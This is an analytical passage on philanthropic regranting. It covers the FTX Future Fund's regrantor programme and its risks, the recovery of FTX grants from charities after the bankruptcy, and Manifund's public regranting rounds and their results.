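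If each of *N* people has an independent chance *p* of approving a harmful project, the chance that at least one approves it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. In one of the paper's examples, each person has about a 16% chance of mistaking a bad project for a good one. With four people, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is about half.

Regrantors may be much more careful than that. Suppose each has only a 2% chance of approving a harmful project, and the fund's staff then stop four in five such projects. The table shows the chance that the project gets funded.

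| Regrantors who consider the project | No central check | Staff judge it once | Staff judge it afresh each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 18% | 4% | 4% |
| 50 | 64% | 13% | 18% |
| 100 | 87% | 17% | 33% |

A hundred regrantors would almost certainly include at least one who approved the project. The central check lowers the risk from 87% to 17%, provided that a refusal is final. If the applicant can return through another regrantor and the staff don't remember the first attempt, the risk almost doubles. A record of refused projects would prevent this, roughly halving the risk with 100 regrantors but making almost no difference with ten.

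In practice, few projects would reach 100 regrantors, and more than half of the Future Fund's regrantors were inactive in June. Their opinions weren't fully independent either, since many probably moved in the same circles and read the same things. If they all made the same mistakes, having 100 of them would add no risk beyond the original 2%, but it would also bring in no new ideas.

The same arithmetic applies to good projects. If an excellent but odd proposal has a 2% chance of convincing any one regrantor, a single funder would almost certainly turn it down, but it would have an 87% chance of convincing at least one of a hundred. *Issues with centralised grantmaking* (2022) included this argument and called it absurd to expect a few grantmakers to identify every project worth funding. Stefan Schubert replied in the comments that spreading out decisions could also lead to more harmful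 grants, and that the risk probably varied by cause and type of project.

Some mistakes also do far more harm than others. A useless project that receives $20,000 wastes only that money, but a project that publishes a way to make a virus spread more easily could kill a great many people, and nobody can take the information back. The Future Fund let regrantors back projects that others found pointless, but gave someone else the power to stop projects that looked dangerous. The recommenders in the S-process had no such veto, which was one of Zvi Mowshowitz's complaints about the process.

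Bostrom and colleagues suggested other remedies, such as sharing information, holding a majority vote or having each person demand stronger evidence when many others could also act. A vote among 100 regrantors would have prevented most harmful grants, but it would have been far too slow for Leach and would probably have rejected many of the small, unusual projects the fund wanted. Bostrom and colleagues also considered the objection that much of what people now recognise as progress came from individuals whom most of their contemporaries opposed. They replied that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that strong deference to authority may have held back too many initiatives in the past.

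Nobody knows how many harmful projects the Future Fund's check stopped, so the four-in-five figure above is an assumption. The fund reported that its screening had blocked a few regrants that looked harmful or otherwise inappropriate. The low number could mean the regrantors were careful, or that the staff, who decided within three days, missed problems. The fund also thought it might have blocked some worthwhile grants because it was unsure about the risks.

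### Whether regrantors should be anonymous

The fund did not publish its list of regrantors. When a reader asked for the list in February, the fund replied that it had no plans to release it. Regrantors could reveal themselves to people they wanted to fund, as Zhang did with Manifold, but applicants had no official way to find them.

The main argument for this was that it protected regrantors from lobbying. In the comments on the FTX Future Fund's June update, one reader asked for the email addresses of every regrantor interested in a given subject. Others replied that regrantors worked part-time and would be flooded with requests. Applicants could also study a regrantor's blog to write the perfect pitch, or try one regrantor after another until somebody agreed. In the table above, the risk rises from 0.4% to at least 13% when an applicant with a harmful project can approach 50 regrantors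 instead of one, even with a central check.

Lobbying can also spoil ordinary friendships. One commenter worried that regrantors would wonder whether everyone who was nice to them wanted money, and said that a former grantmaker had quit partly because of the flattery.

But people who already knew a regrantor could still lobby them. An unpublished list favours applicants who hear the right gossip, go to the right parties or live in the San Francisco Bay Area, where much of the community is. Secrecy also makes favouritism harder to spot. The fund checked for conflicts of interest, but it had only a few staff and depended on what regrantors told it about their friendships. If the fund had published the names of both regrantor and recipient, someone who knew them both might have noticed a problem the staff missed.

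Outsiders also had no way to hold individual regrantors to account. The fund published many of its regrants, but someone who thought five of them were foolish could not tell whether one person had chosen all five. Good regrantors couldn't build a public record that would help another donor choose them later.

The open call had made the secrecy easier to defend, because strangers could apply through it. After it closed in March, an unknown applicant had to hope that a regrantor would find them. One commenter suggested that regrantors publish anonymous descriptions of what they were looking for, with an application form attached. This would have let strangers apply without exposing regrantors to social pressure, but it would not have made regrantors more accountable.

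A regranting contest run by the website Clearer Thinking that autumn was much more open. Applicants could publish their proposals, and people bet on Manifold on which ones would win. Some applicants answered objections in detail. The blogger Trevor Klee criticised several proposals as a waste of money or worse. He thought that so much funding was turning effective altruism from a movement whose members expected to give money into one whose members expected to receive it. Clearer Thinking replied that he had misdescribed some of the projects, and one of the people running the betting argued that most funders receive similar proposals but keep them private.

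That exchange shows a benefit and a drawback of publicity. Klee could question the spending only because the applications were public, but the applicants had to put up with a stranger calling their work a grift after a quick look. Publishing the regrantors' names and reasons after each grant seems better than the Future Fund's approach, at least for large grants. The information would have come out too late for anyone to lobby over that grant, though it would still have drawn some lobbying for the next one. Manifund, which credits the Future Fund with pioneering regranting, chose to name its regrantors and publish their reasoning.

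### What the trial could not settle

The regranting trial was due to finish at the end of September, after which the fund planned to review the process and the quality of the grants more systematically. It was also working on a standard way to estimate cost-effectiveness. Until then, staff had mostly made rough calculations only when they disagreed about a large grant or about whether to fund an area. Fortune (2022) reported that the team resigned on 10 November. According to akrolsmir, none of its members now works in grantmaking.

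The staff therefore based their June assessment of regranting on first impressions of grants that were at most a few months old. They had asked whether the programme would start good new projects and bring capable people into the field, but said it was too early to tell on either question. They had also designed the programme they were assessing, although they judged the open call, which they had designed too, less favourably.

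Because the fund chose partly at random who received a budget, it could have produced much better evidence of what a personal budget adds to a good suggestion. If it had randomly made some people regrantors and similar people recommenders, it could have waited a few years and compared the projects the two groups backed. The June update gave no separate results for recommenders.

A reader of the update suggested another test, using the scores from the open call. Applications that just missed the funding cutoff were probably almost as good as those that just made it. If the fund had followed both groups for several years, any large difference between them would mostly have come from the money. Without tracking rejected applicants, a funder can see that a project went well but not whether it would have gone just as well without the grant.

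This work is difficult now because the collapse changed what happened to the projects. A project that closed in 2023 may have been a poor choice, or a good one that never received its next payment. The regrantors also had more money than they could use, so they rarely had to turn down one good project to pay for another. The Future Fund's trial therefore gives little evidence of how well regrantors make that choice, which a donor with $2 million to divide among ten of them would need to know.

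## The collapse of FTX and the recovery of grants

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, a day after the Future Fund's staff resigned. More than $8 billion of its customers' money was missing, and a New York jury convicted Sam Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. In an open letter quoted in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022), the staff said they were devastated that the fund would probably not pay many of the grants it had promised.

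The effect on grantees depended on whether their grant had been promised, received or spent. A researcher who had left a job because of a promised grant now had no income. A charity that had already spent its grant might have to repay it with money it didn't have. People whose grants were still in the bank did not know whether they could use them to pay the rent.

At least 20 researchers at leading universities had won grants of more than $100,000 each, according to ABI (2023), a bankruptcy institute's summary of a Reuters report. Some never received the money, and others were trying to repay their grants before anyone ordered them to.

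Grantees with a binding agreement could file a claim for what FTX owed them. They would be unsecured creditors, with no collateral to seize, and in November 2022 nobody knew whether such creditors would get anything.

### Emergency grants

Open Philanthropy, the obvious alternative funder, had just paused most of its longtermist funding, which is aimed at the very long-term future. It said in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* that it would still honour existing commitments, prevent damaging disruption to its core grantees and consider urgent requests.

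Open Philanthropy then invited applications from Future Fund grantees who worked on biosecurity, AI risk or building the effective altruism community. Grantees could apply if they had never received their grant money, or if they had received it but wanted to set it aside for FTX's customers. Open Philanthropy warned applicants not to assume that it would replace money they gave back.

Open Philanthropy recommended $753,162 to help individual grantees move to other work, about as much as four average Future Fund regrants. This figure excludes its emergency grants to organisations, which it recorded separately.

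Nonlinear, a small AI safety charity, offered grants of less than $10,000 to people facing an immediate crisis. The application form took under ten minutes to complete. The money came from Nonlinear's own staff and other individual donors. Nonlinear had not decided whether it was right, or even legal, to spend money from the Future Fund. It later closed applications and directed people to Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

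### How an estate can take back a gift

When a company goes bankrupt, administrators take charge of its remaining assets, known as the estate, and divide them among the creditors. A clawback is a legal demand that someone return money the company paid them before it failed. Without clawbacks, the people running a failing company could give its last assets to their friends and leave the creditors with nothing.

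In *Thoughts on legal concerns surrounding the FTX situation* (2022), Open Philanthropy's managing counsel, who posts online as Molly, described the two main types of claim.

A preference claim covers payments in the 90 days before the bankruptcy, which for FTX means from mid-August 2022. It is meant for cases where a company pays off one creditor and not the others. A gift doesn't pay off a debt, although a payment that FTX had to make under a signed grant agreement might. Molly thought the estate would probably ask grantees to return grants from this period. A commenter's notes from talking to lawyers suggested that preference claims were very unlikely to apply to Future Fund grantees. Both could be right, since the estate could demand money even if its legal claim was weak.

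A fraudulent transfer claim goes back two years and is more dangerous for charities. The estate can win even if the recipient is innocent. It must show either that the company actually intended to hinder, delay or defraud its creditors, or that the company was insolvent and got less than "reasonably equivalent value" for its money, regardless of intent.

Charities are exposed to recovery claims because they give the donor almost nothing in return. Suppose a company has $100 million in assets and owes $150 million, so its creditors can expect 67 cents on the dollar. If it gives $10 million to a malaria charity, the charity may save thousands of lives, but the creditors now get only 60 cents. Commenters on Molly's post discussed whether a donation could count as a purchase because it improves the company's reputation. One sceptic pointed out that courts look at whether the company received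 financial value. Charities that settled never tested the argument in court.

The estate can also use state law, which often goes back four years. Roughly, FTX's estate had these options:

| When FTX or Alameda paid | Claims the estate could bring |
|---|---|
| Before November 2018 | Probably none |
| November 2018 to November 2020 | Fraudulent transfer, under state law |
| November 2020 to mid-August 2022 | Fraudulent transfer, under federal or state law |
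| Mid-August to 11 November 2022 | Fraudulent transfer, and preference if the payment settled a debt |

Nearly all of the Future Fund's grants were from 2022, so the estate could pursue them under federal law.

A 1998 US law, the Religious Liberty and Charitable Donation Protection Act, stops a bankruptcy estate from taking back donations merely because the donor was insolvent, as long as they came to no more than 15% of the donor's income that year or fitted the donor's usual pattern of giving. However, it covers only gifts from individuals, and FTX's grants came from companies. It also doesn't apply if the donor intended to defraud creditors.

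Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, thought that extending the law to companies and foundations would be a substantial improvement. A commenter replied that this would not have helped Lightcone, because of the fraud, and that it could encourage bosses who saw their company failing to give its money to their favourite charities. Lightcone had received all its FTX money within about seven months. The commenter also thought it fair for creditors to recover something, since a charity has had some use of the money and the victims have had none.

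Money that has passed through a second organisation can still be recovered, but less easily. The FTX Foundation itself did not go bankrupt, but a commenter on another post by Molly explained that this alone would not protect the people it paid. A recipient further down the chain has an extra defence if they gave something of value for the money, acted in good faith and didn't know that the original payment could be undone. The charity that took the money directly from FTX could not use this defence, but a researcher who did a year's work for a regranted salary might be able to.

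The estate had two years from the bankruptcy to sue, so the deadline was in November 2024. A demand letter didn't extend it, but a recipient could agree to an extension while the two sides negotiated.

### What charities paid back

FTX's law firm, Sullivan & Cromwell, listed more than 1,200 charitable donations and started with the largest. A court-appointed examiner reported in 2024 that the estate had recovered about $70 million from over 50 nonprofits without suing any of them. The firm decided that the smallest donations were worth less than the cost of recovering them. But Molly, who quoted these findings, knew of many people who had received demand letters for grants below $50,000, so it is unclear how small a grant had to be for the firm not to pursue it.

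Effective Ventures, a pair of linked charities in the US and the UK, made one of the largest repayments. It acted as fiscal sponsor for projects including the Centre for Effective Altruism, the careers charity 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income. It paid the estate $26,786,503, the full amount the two charities had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. That would be nearly two-fifths of the examiner's $70 million.

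The US charity paid about $22.5 million of this. In return, the estate gave up its claim to roughly $2.7 million from 2018 and 2019. In a discussion Habryka started, one commenter thought the US charity probably had no workable defence for the 2022 money. The commenter thought it had a much stronger case for the 2018 money, most of which was more than four years old. It was also less clear that Alameda, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, had been insolvent in 2018.

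Most of the US charity's 2022 money had been for the Centre for Effective Altruism and Longview Philanthropy, with $2.5 million for the Atlas Fellowship. Effective Ventures promised not to use other donors' money to pay the estate without their consent.

GiveWell, which had never dealt with FTX directly, received $1.5 million of FTX money through another charity, the New Venture Fund, and passed it on to its recommended charities in May 2022. The estate proposed that GiveWell and the New Venture Fund each repay half, less their legal and administrative costs. In May 2024, GiveWell returned $625,000, its half less $125,000 for costs, from its unrestricted funds. The settlement protected the recipient charities from any claim.

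BERI, the Berkeley charity that used to distribute Jaan Tallinn's grants, returned all of its FTX money under a settlement. Pollard and Randles (2023) reported that Stanford University also promised to return all of its FTX gifts, after the FTX estate valued them at $5.5 million in a lawsuit.

Lightcone was less able to pay. FTX had encouraged it to expand aggressively, and it had bought a hotel in Berkeley for $16.5 million and spent about $6 million renovating it. In May 2024 the estate sued Lightcone and its fiscal sponsor, the Center for Applied Rationality, for fraudulent transfer, according to PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024). In the complaint, the estate listed $4.9 million in transfers and accused the sponsor of ignoring its letters for months, according to Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on ‘right-wing’ conference venue*.

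The estate also wanted the $1 million deposit FTX had put down on the hotel. Habryka said that the escrow company holding the deposit was due to return it the week FTX failed, and then couldn't find anyone at FTX to send it to.

Lightcone Infrastructure settled for $1.7 million, just over a third of the $4.9 million in the complaint. Lightcone's *The Lightcone is nothing without its people* describes the settlement as around half of what the organisation received from the Future Fund, and puts its legal fees at another 15%.

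Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's parent organisation provided the $1.7 million as an advance on future grants. Tallinn expects to pay only half of any grant the fund's recommenders award Lightcone until the withheld half totals $1.29 million. If they award it $500,000 a year, this will take just over five years. Tallinn has therefore helped repay FTX's victims, and Lightcone will have less to spend for years because of grants it received in 2022.

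Around the two-year deadline, the estate filed some 25 more lawsuits. The best-known targets were financiers and companies rather than charities, according to The Block's *FTX sues exploiter who filed bankruptcy claim, Scaramucci, Storybook Brawl developers*. Under US bankruptcy law, grantees the estate had not sued by then should be safe unless they had agreed to extend the deadline. Grantees in other countries may have to wait longer, since the limit in New Zealand, for example, can be six years.

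The final amount recovered from charities is still unclear, because the examiner's count came before Lightcone's settlement. It is also unclear how many grantees agreed to extensions. Because so many charities settled, the next charity with a fraudulent donor will have little guidance on whether its work could count as value.

### Whether to return money without being forced

The simplest argument for returning the money was that it had never been Bankman-Fried's to give. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on making AI systems safe, had not spent most of its grant and had other supporters willing to replace it, so it set the money aside. In *Funding from FTX*, ARC called the decision straightforward but said it might reconsider if FTX's customers unexpectedly got everything back. It thought the decision was harder for charities that had already spent the money, especially on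 projects they would not otherwise have started. ARC returned its grant in 2024, minus legal and administrative expenses.

*The case for actively assisting FTX clawbacks* argued that grantees should actively help the estate recover the money. Its author later added a commenter's warning, in capital letters, that this was probably very bad legal advice.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disagreed on 12 November, the day after the bankruptcy, arguing that people should not harm themselves by returning money for work they had already done. In his view, someone who spent six months on research for a $30,000 grant had earned it much as a cleaner at FTX's offices had earned their wages. Unlike the cleaner, the researcher probably hadn't given FTX anything of value, which matters in law, but both had worked in good faith and had probably spent the money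 on rent.

Habryka would probably have returned the money if Lightcone had still had it. By the time the fraud became clear, Lightcone had spent the money or committed it in contracts, and the organisation was in debt until about the third quarter of 2023. That year, Habryka asked Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund for money to give to FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy refused, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave Lightcone barely enough to cover its existing bills.

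A refusal like Open Philanthropy's is easy to defend. A charity that has spent its grant can return it only by using someone else's donation, at the expense of a donor who did nothing wrong or the work the donation would have funded. This is a good reason not to demand full repayment from every grantee, but it applies much less to a charity with large reserves or a building it could sell.

Lawyers also discouraged early repayment. Every bankruptcy lawyer Habryka interviewed told him to wait before replying to the estate, because it was not yet clear whether the estate could settle, and the estate could use anything he said against Lightcone. He now thinks that not replying was a mistake, and that "my lawyer told me so" is a bad excuse for immoral behaviour. A grantee could have avoided much of this problem by setting the money aside and waiting for a settlement that protected the grantee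 from further claims.

The argument changed when it became clear that FTX's customers would get their money back. By May 2024 the estate expected to have up to $16.3 billion to distribute and owed about $11 billion to customers and other non-governmental creditors, according to Bloomberg's *FTX has billions more than needed to pay*. Most customers were due to receive 118% of the value of their holdings on the day of the bankruptcy, and most have since been repaid on that basis. The $70 million from charities was less than half a percent of the estate's total, so it made little difference to customers.

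However, the 118% is based on prices in November 2022, when the crypto market was very low. Customers would not benefit from the rise in prices since then (The Trusted Professional, 2024). If a customer's coins had tripled in price by the time the estate paid out, 118% of their old value would buy back only about 39% of them.

The recovery was also mostly luck, as it came largely from rising crypto prices. Lewis Kaplan, the judge in Bankman-Fried's criminal case, compared the claim that nobody had lost anything to a thief robbing the Federal Reserve, spending the money on lottery tickets and happening to win. Grantees who kept unspent money in 2022 could not have known that customers would recover so much. A grantee deciding today has a better case for keeping unspent money, since customers have received the dollar value of their accounts and the estate has stopped pursuing small sums.

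Some recipients still don't want FTX's money. *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite* describes how its author received $33,000, had about a fifth of it left, and tried to return that after the legal deadline had passed. The estate never replied, so the author planned to give the money to Feeding America, a network of food banks, because it had nothing to do with the causes FTX supported. The author's main concern was that people who benefit from theft, even for good causes, weaken the trust that lets an economy produce enough wealth to give away. The donation won't compensate FTX's customers, but it means the author hasn't profited from the fraud.

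### What leaders had been told about Bankman-Fried

Bankman-Fried and Tara Mac Aulay, who had run the Centre for Effective Altruism, had started Alameda in 2017 to make money for effective altruist causes. They planned to donate half of the profits. Tallinn lent it ether worth $110 million, and another donor invested $6 million.

In April 2018 Mac Aulay and three other executives tried to buy Bankman-Fried out. They accused him of misreporting numbers, neglecting the accounts and failing to tell investors about poor results. According to TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*, he refused to leave, so all four resigned, along with about half of the firm's 30 employees.

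TIME's sources said that Mac Aulay and others then told Will MacAskill, Nick Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky, later co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, that Bankman-Fried was dishonest and had taken full ownership of Alameda after promising to share it. One person wrote in an email that MacAskill had dismissed such concerns as "rumor". Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* had already reported that the movement's leaders discussed his conduct that year. Bankman-Fried left the board of the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2019, for reasons the centre has not explained.

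Beckstead later ran the Future Fund, and MacAskill advised it. In 2022, when Elon Musk was buying Twitter, MacAskill offered to introduce him to Bankman-Fried. Musk asked whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried, and MacAskill replied, "Very much so!" By TIME's count, the Future Fund gave about $33 million to organisations connected to MacAskill.

Many of TIME's sources were anonymous, and some had been on the losing side of the dispute at Alameda. MacAskill and Beckstead declined to answer detailed questions while an investigation was under way. The sources did not claim to have warned anyone about a crime, and prosecutors dated the fraud from 2019, after the sources had left. Another former Alameda employee pointed out in *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article* that people who left before FTX existed could not have known first-hand what it later did with customers' money.

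This is a good defence against the charge that the leaders ignored a fraud, but it does less to justify how much they relied on Bankman-Fried. A report of poor accounts and broken promises is a reason to ask who controls the company and whether anyone checks its books, and a reason not to vouch for its owner, even if it doesn't prove that he will steal. The leaders may have had good reasons to discount what they heard, particularly as some of them already distrusted Mac Aulay because of disagreements at the Centre for Effective Altruism, but they have not explained these reasons in detail.

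### The inquiries into Effective Ventures

Effective Ventures hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. Mintz held dozens of interviews, reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents, and found no evidence that any of the charity's staff, project leaders or trustees had known about the fraud. Effective Ventures announced this finding in December 2023 but published no further details, because doing so could expose people who had spoken in confidence and weaken its legal privilege.

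Those constraints are real, and witnesses might have said much less if they had expected their words to be published. But the published finding covers only knowledge of the crime. It doesn't cover how the leaders responded to the 2018 warnings. MacAskill and Beckstead had declined to discuss that response until the investigation was over. Effective Ventures acknowledged that knowledge of the crime was not the only concern, and planned to share some lessons later.

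The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, opened its own inquiry into the UK charity in December 2022. Two of the charity's trustees had also worked with FTX, one as chief executive of the FTX Foundation and the other as an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund. The Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024) concluded that it had not always been clear whether the two were acting for the charity or for the foundation.

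The commission found no evidence that either trustee had acted against the charity's interests. But the charity had not trained trustees on conflicts of interest, and it did not require new trustees to declare possible conflicts until October 2022, a month before FTX failed. It also had no dedicated finance team until 2022 and had not consistently followed its own financial rules.

The commission was much more positive about how the charity responded to the collapse. The other trustees excluded the two with links to FTX from decisions about the bankruptcy and set aside the £3.3 million and $300,000 of FTX money the charity still held. They also obtained from the National Crime Agency a defence against money laundering, which allows someone to handle money they suspect is criminal without committing an offence. Both excluded trustees resigned during the inquiry.

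Effective Ventures (2024) welcomed the report as a finding of "no wrongdoing". This fairly summarises the commission's judgement of the trustees' conduct, but it leaves out the weaknesses that let two people be involved in both giving and receiving a large gift.

In December 2023 Effective Ventures announced that it would split the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours, Giving What We Can and its other projects into independent legal entities, each with its own leadership, staff and board. It expected this to take one or two years.

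Having one legal owner had made the projects quick to start, but it also exposed them to each other's legal risks. If a court had ordered Effective Ventures to repay a gift for one project, the others could have lost money too. Separate charities avoid this problem, but each has to pay for its own lawyers and accountants, and a small charity may be no better at managing conflicts of interest than Effective Ventures was in 2021. The break-up also does not reduce funding concentration, because the new charities can all still depend on the same donor.

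### What checks on a donor could achieve

Effective Ventures now investigates its donors more rigorously, though no charity could probably have uncovered the fraud at FTX this way. Commenters on Lightcone's case discussed whether charities should have stronger protection from clawbacks if a company that makes large donations has passed a comprehensive audit. No charity could have insisted on such an audit by itself, and it would have had to cover Alameda as well as FTX, because Alameda was spending the customers' money.

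A charity could more easily have found out that half of Alameda's staff had quit in 2018 and why. Someone with a $5,000 grant for a summer project can't be expected to check this, but the largest recipients and the people running the fund can. At FTX, the people best placed to check on the donor worked for him, and some were also trustees of charities he funded. A charity can easily avoid this conflict of interest by having trustees with no link to the donor decide whether to accept the money.

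A charity can also limit the damage without knowing anything bad about the donor. Suppose it receives $1 million and thinks there is a 5% chance that the donor will go bankrupt within two years and the estate will demand everything back. The expected repayment is $50,000, so the gift is still well worth accepting. But if the demand comes, it will probably arrive just after the donor's other payments have stopped. A charity that has spent the whole grant and hired staff in the hope of another would have to find up to $1 million and replace its income at the same time.

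## Manifund and regranting in public

Manifund is a US charity with a website where people post projects that need money, and regrantors and ordinary donors choose which to fund. Austin Chen started it in 2023 as the charitable arm of Manifold, a prediction-market company that had raised money from a Future Fund regrantor. The collapse of FTX had left applicants waiting especially long for small grants. Manifund used the Future Fund's regranting method, but it named its regrantors and published their reasons for each grant.

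### The rounds from 2023 to 2026

In May 2023 Manifund met an anonymous donor, whom it calls D, who liked the Future Fund's programme and put up $1.5 million for a similar one. The new programme was built on openness, but more than three-quarters of its money came from this anonymous donor. D chose five regrantors, with budgets of up to about $400,000 each. Manifund chose eleven more, with about $50,000 each, and funded them mainly from a grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

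The regrantors were unpaid. D's five regrantors were eminent and busy, and Manifund concluded that even $400,000 was too little to make most of them spend much time looking for grants. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, was the exception and made nine grants. Until the last weeks of December, much of D's money looked likely to go unspent. Then three regrantors recommended more grants than the budget could cover, and Manifund had to reject two that it would have approved at any other time.

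| Round | Regrantors | Starting budget for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 16 | about $50,000, or up to $400,000 | about $1.9 million given |
| 2024 to early 2025 | not stated | $250,000 for at least one | about $1.2 million given |
| 2025 to mid-2026 | 13 | $100,000 or more | $2.0 million given |
| Next round | 10 to 35 | $50,000 to $200,000 | $2 million to $5 million sought |

The second total is an estimate, equal to the $5.1 million in Manifund's *Where regrantors give* minus the totals for the rounds before and after it.

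Manifund (2025) had raised $2.25 million when it announced its first ten regrantors for 2025. Three of the ten do not appear among the people who made the round's 146 grants.

In late summer 2026 Manifund was still raising money for the next round. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) proposed repeating the 2025 programme with $2 million. With $5 million, Manifund would give $200,000 each to 15 proven regrantors and $50,000 each to 20 others. Manifund also wanted employees of AI companies to fund part of their own regranting budgets.

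### One grant from proposal to final report

In summer 2023 Jesse Hoogland and three colleagues posted a proposal on Manifund for six months of research on "developmental interpretability". A neural network, the kind of program behind modern AI, may acquire much of its internal structure in sudden shifts during training. The team hoped that studying those shifts would help explain how the trained network works. It had no other funding yet but had applied to two more funders, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

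Manifund's form includes a question about how a project could do harm. The team replied that its research might help others build more capable AI, though it thought the risk was quite low for the next year. It said it would not explain publicly how this could happen and planned a confidential study of the risk instead, so readers had no way to judge the danger themselves.

Rachel Weinberg, Manifund's engineer and a regrantor herself, offered to add 10% to whatever another regrantor gave, according to Manifund's *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)*. Hubinger accepted and gave $100,000. He had mentored Hoogland at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and wrote that he believed the team was quite capable of tackling the problem. Two more regrantors, Marcus Abramovitch and MATS co-director Ryan Kidd, also contributed, and the total reached $143,200.

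Hubinger's mentoring made him better able to judge the team but less impartial. Manifund mentioned the connection in its published account, so donors could judge it for themselves. Some regrantors declare much weaker ties. For example, on a grant involving an Australian AI safety group, Kidd disclosed an unpaid advisory role there, an unpaid invitation to speak at a conference and past travel funding for other events.

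Before Manifund pays, the recipient signs an agreement not to spend the money on election campaigns and, in almost all cases, not to lobby. Staff then check that the grant is legal, benefits the public and fits the charity's mission, according to Manifold for Charity's *Process for selecting grantees*. Staff, but not donors, can veto a grant for any reason, though they usually defer to the regrantor. Manifund sets a stricter standard for projects in which the regrantor is involved, and generally does not let regrantors pay their own salaries.

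In 2023 Manifund expected a grant to take less than two weeks from the first conversation. By 2025 it could get money into a recipient's bank account within a week of the regrantor's recommendation. It charges donors 5% of their gift. Manifund's *Ways to give* argues that the fee is a useful test of whether the service is worth the price, because donors will stop paying if it isn't.

The 5% leaves out the regrantors' time. Manifund would like each of them to spend at least five hours a month on the work, or 780 hours a year for 13 people. At $100 an hour, paying them would cost $78,000, nearly another 4% of what they gave in the 2025 round.

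Hoogland's team launched Timaeus in October 2023, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund soon gave it $455,000. Timaeus later returned to Manifund to ask for $670,000 for four further projects, and received $80,680. Timaeus' *Final update and close-out* (2026), published more than a year after that work had ended, reports that the team skipped one project and never built the detector for hidden behaviour in AI that it had planned in another, though someone else completed something similar. Ideas from the other two went into papers, at least one of which had a different funder.

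That update was late, but grantees of many funders never publish one. Manifund admitted in its review of 2023 that regrantors and recipients had little contact after the money had gone out.

### What the regrants paid for

Most regrants are small. The 146 grants in the 2025 round averaged about $14,000, but half were for less than about $6,500. Ten grants of $50,000 or more made up over two-fifths of the money. Kidd made 38 grants, none above $20,000. Neel Nanda, who leads a research team at Google DeepMind, gave $200,000 in a single grant to Forethought, a group that studies how the world should prepare for superintelligent AI.

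Technical AI safety received $1.57 million of the $2.06 million that Manifund sent out in 2023, or about three-quarters. AI also dominated the 2025 round, where the eight projects that received the most money were all about AI. The grants to other causes were mostly tiny, such as $400 for a campaign against killing male chicks.

Several early grants went to people who later became prominent:

| Recipient | Regrants | What happened next |
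|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | $335,000 in 2023 | Grew from eight people to about forty, and tests AI models for scheming |
| ChinaTalk | $38,000 in 2023 and 2024 | Went from a part-time newsletter on China and technology to five full-time staff |
| Rob Long | $7,200 in 2023 | Founded Eleos AI, which assessed the welfare of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 |
| Neuronpedia | $2,500 in 2023 | Built tools for studying neural networks that DeepMind and Anthropic use |
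| WMDP | $190,000 in 2024 | Became a standard test of dangerous knowledge in AI models |

Long's grant is probably the best example of the case for regranting, because a fund that waits for applications might never have heard from him. The regrantor Joel Becker found that Long, a leading expert on AI consciousness, was unsure whether to ask for even a desk and access to AI models. Becker paid for five weeks of research so that Long would not have to spend them applying for jobs.

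Apollo is a weaker example, since it had already raised $2 million elsewhere. Manifund also chose these successes with hindsight, after asking an AI model to rank its past regrants. Even a mediocre programme would have a few successes among 201 projects.

*What makes a good "regrant"?* (Richardson, 2025), a more balanced review by a new member of Manifund's staff, described three grants that suited the programme and three that did not. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave $200,000 to the research group Epoch AI for a test of AI abilities that the public proposal barely described. Dan Hendrycks gave $250,000 to a publication run by the Center for AI Safety, which he directs. Adam Gleave gave $100,000 to SaferAI, a policy group that Richardson feared was growing too fast for its inexperienced leaders.

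These three grants came to $550,000, more than a tenth of all money regranted so far. Chen added that they might still be good uses of money, but that each was a large grant from one very busy person to an organisation that already had other funders. Hendrycks objected that the publication was only weeks old and that his earlier grant for WMDP, which had similar features, would have been a fairer example. He has a point, since Manifund now counts WMDP among its greatest successes. A regrantor's involvement in a project doesn't make the grant a bad one, but it does mean that a donor who trusts Hendrycks to find other people's projects has funded his own.

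### The claim of a 53-fold return

In 2026 Timaeus merged into a new organisation called Resolution, which received Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) used that grant to estimate what its first regrants to Timaeus would have earned if Timaeus had been a start-up.

Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023. Manifund credited Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's grant, or $32 million, 53 times that amount. At that rate, the original $143,000 would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million that Manifund's entire regranting programme had cost.

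However, this calculation doesn't account for the smaller share that investors in a start-up own after each new round of investment. If funders in 2024, 2025 and 2026 had each bought a fifth of the organisation, the 2023 investors would have kept 0.8³, or about 51%, of their original share. Their return would fall to about 27 times, and Manifund's stake would be worth $3.9 million, less than the programme cost. The 20% is also a guess, and halving it would halve the result again.

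A deeper problem with the comparison is that the $160 million is a cost. It shows that Coefficient Giving has great confidence in Resolution, but nobody yet knows whether the research will make AI safer. Richardson also thought that Timaeus would probably have found its other funding anyway. The regrants let it start earlier, by several months according to Hoogland. This could be worth a lot if AI is advancing quickly, but it is much less than the whole organisation.

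At a midpoint review in September 2023, Manifund's donor D judged the grants somewhat better than expected. Nearly all other evaluation has come from Manifund itself, which needs good results to raise money for the next round.

### Compared with the Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund, which began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, supports similar people with grants of similar size. It gives $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals, independent researchers and new projects. Donors contribute to a single pool, and fund managers, most of them part-time and paid, decide how to spend it.

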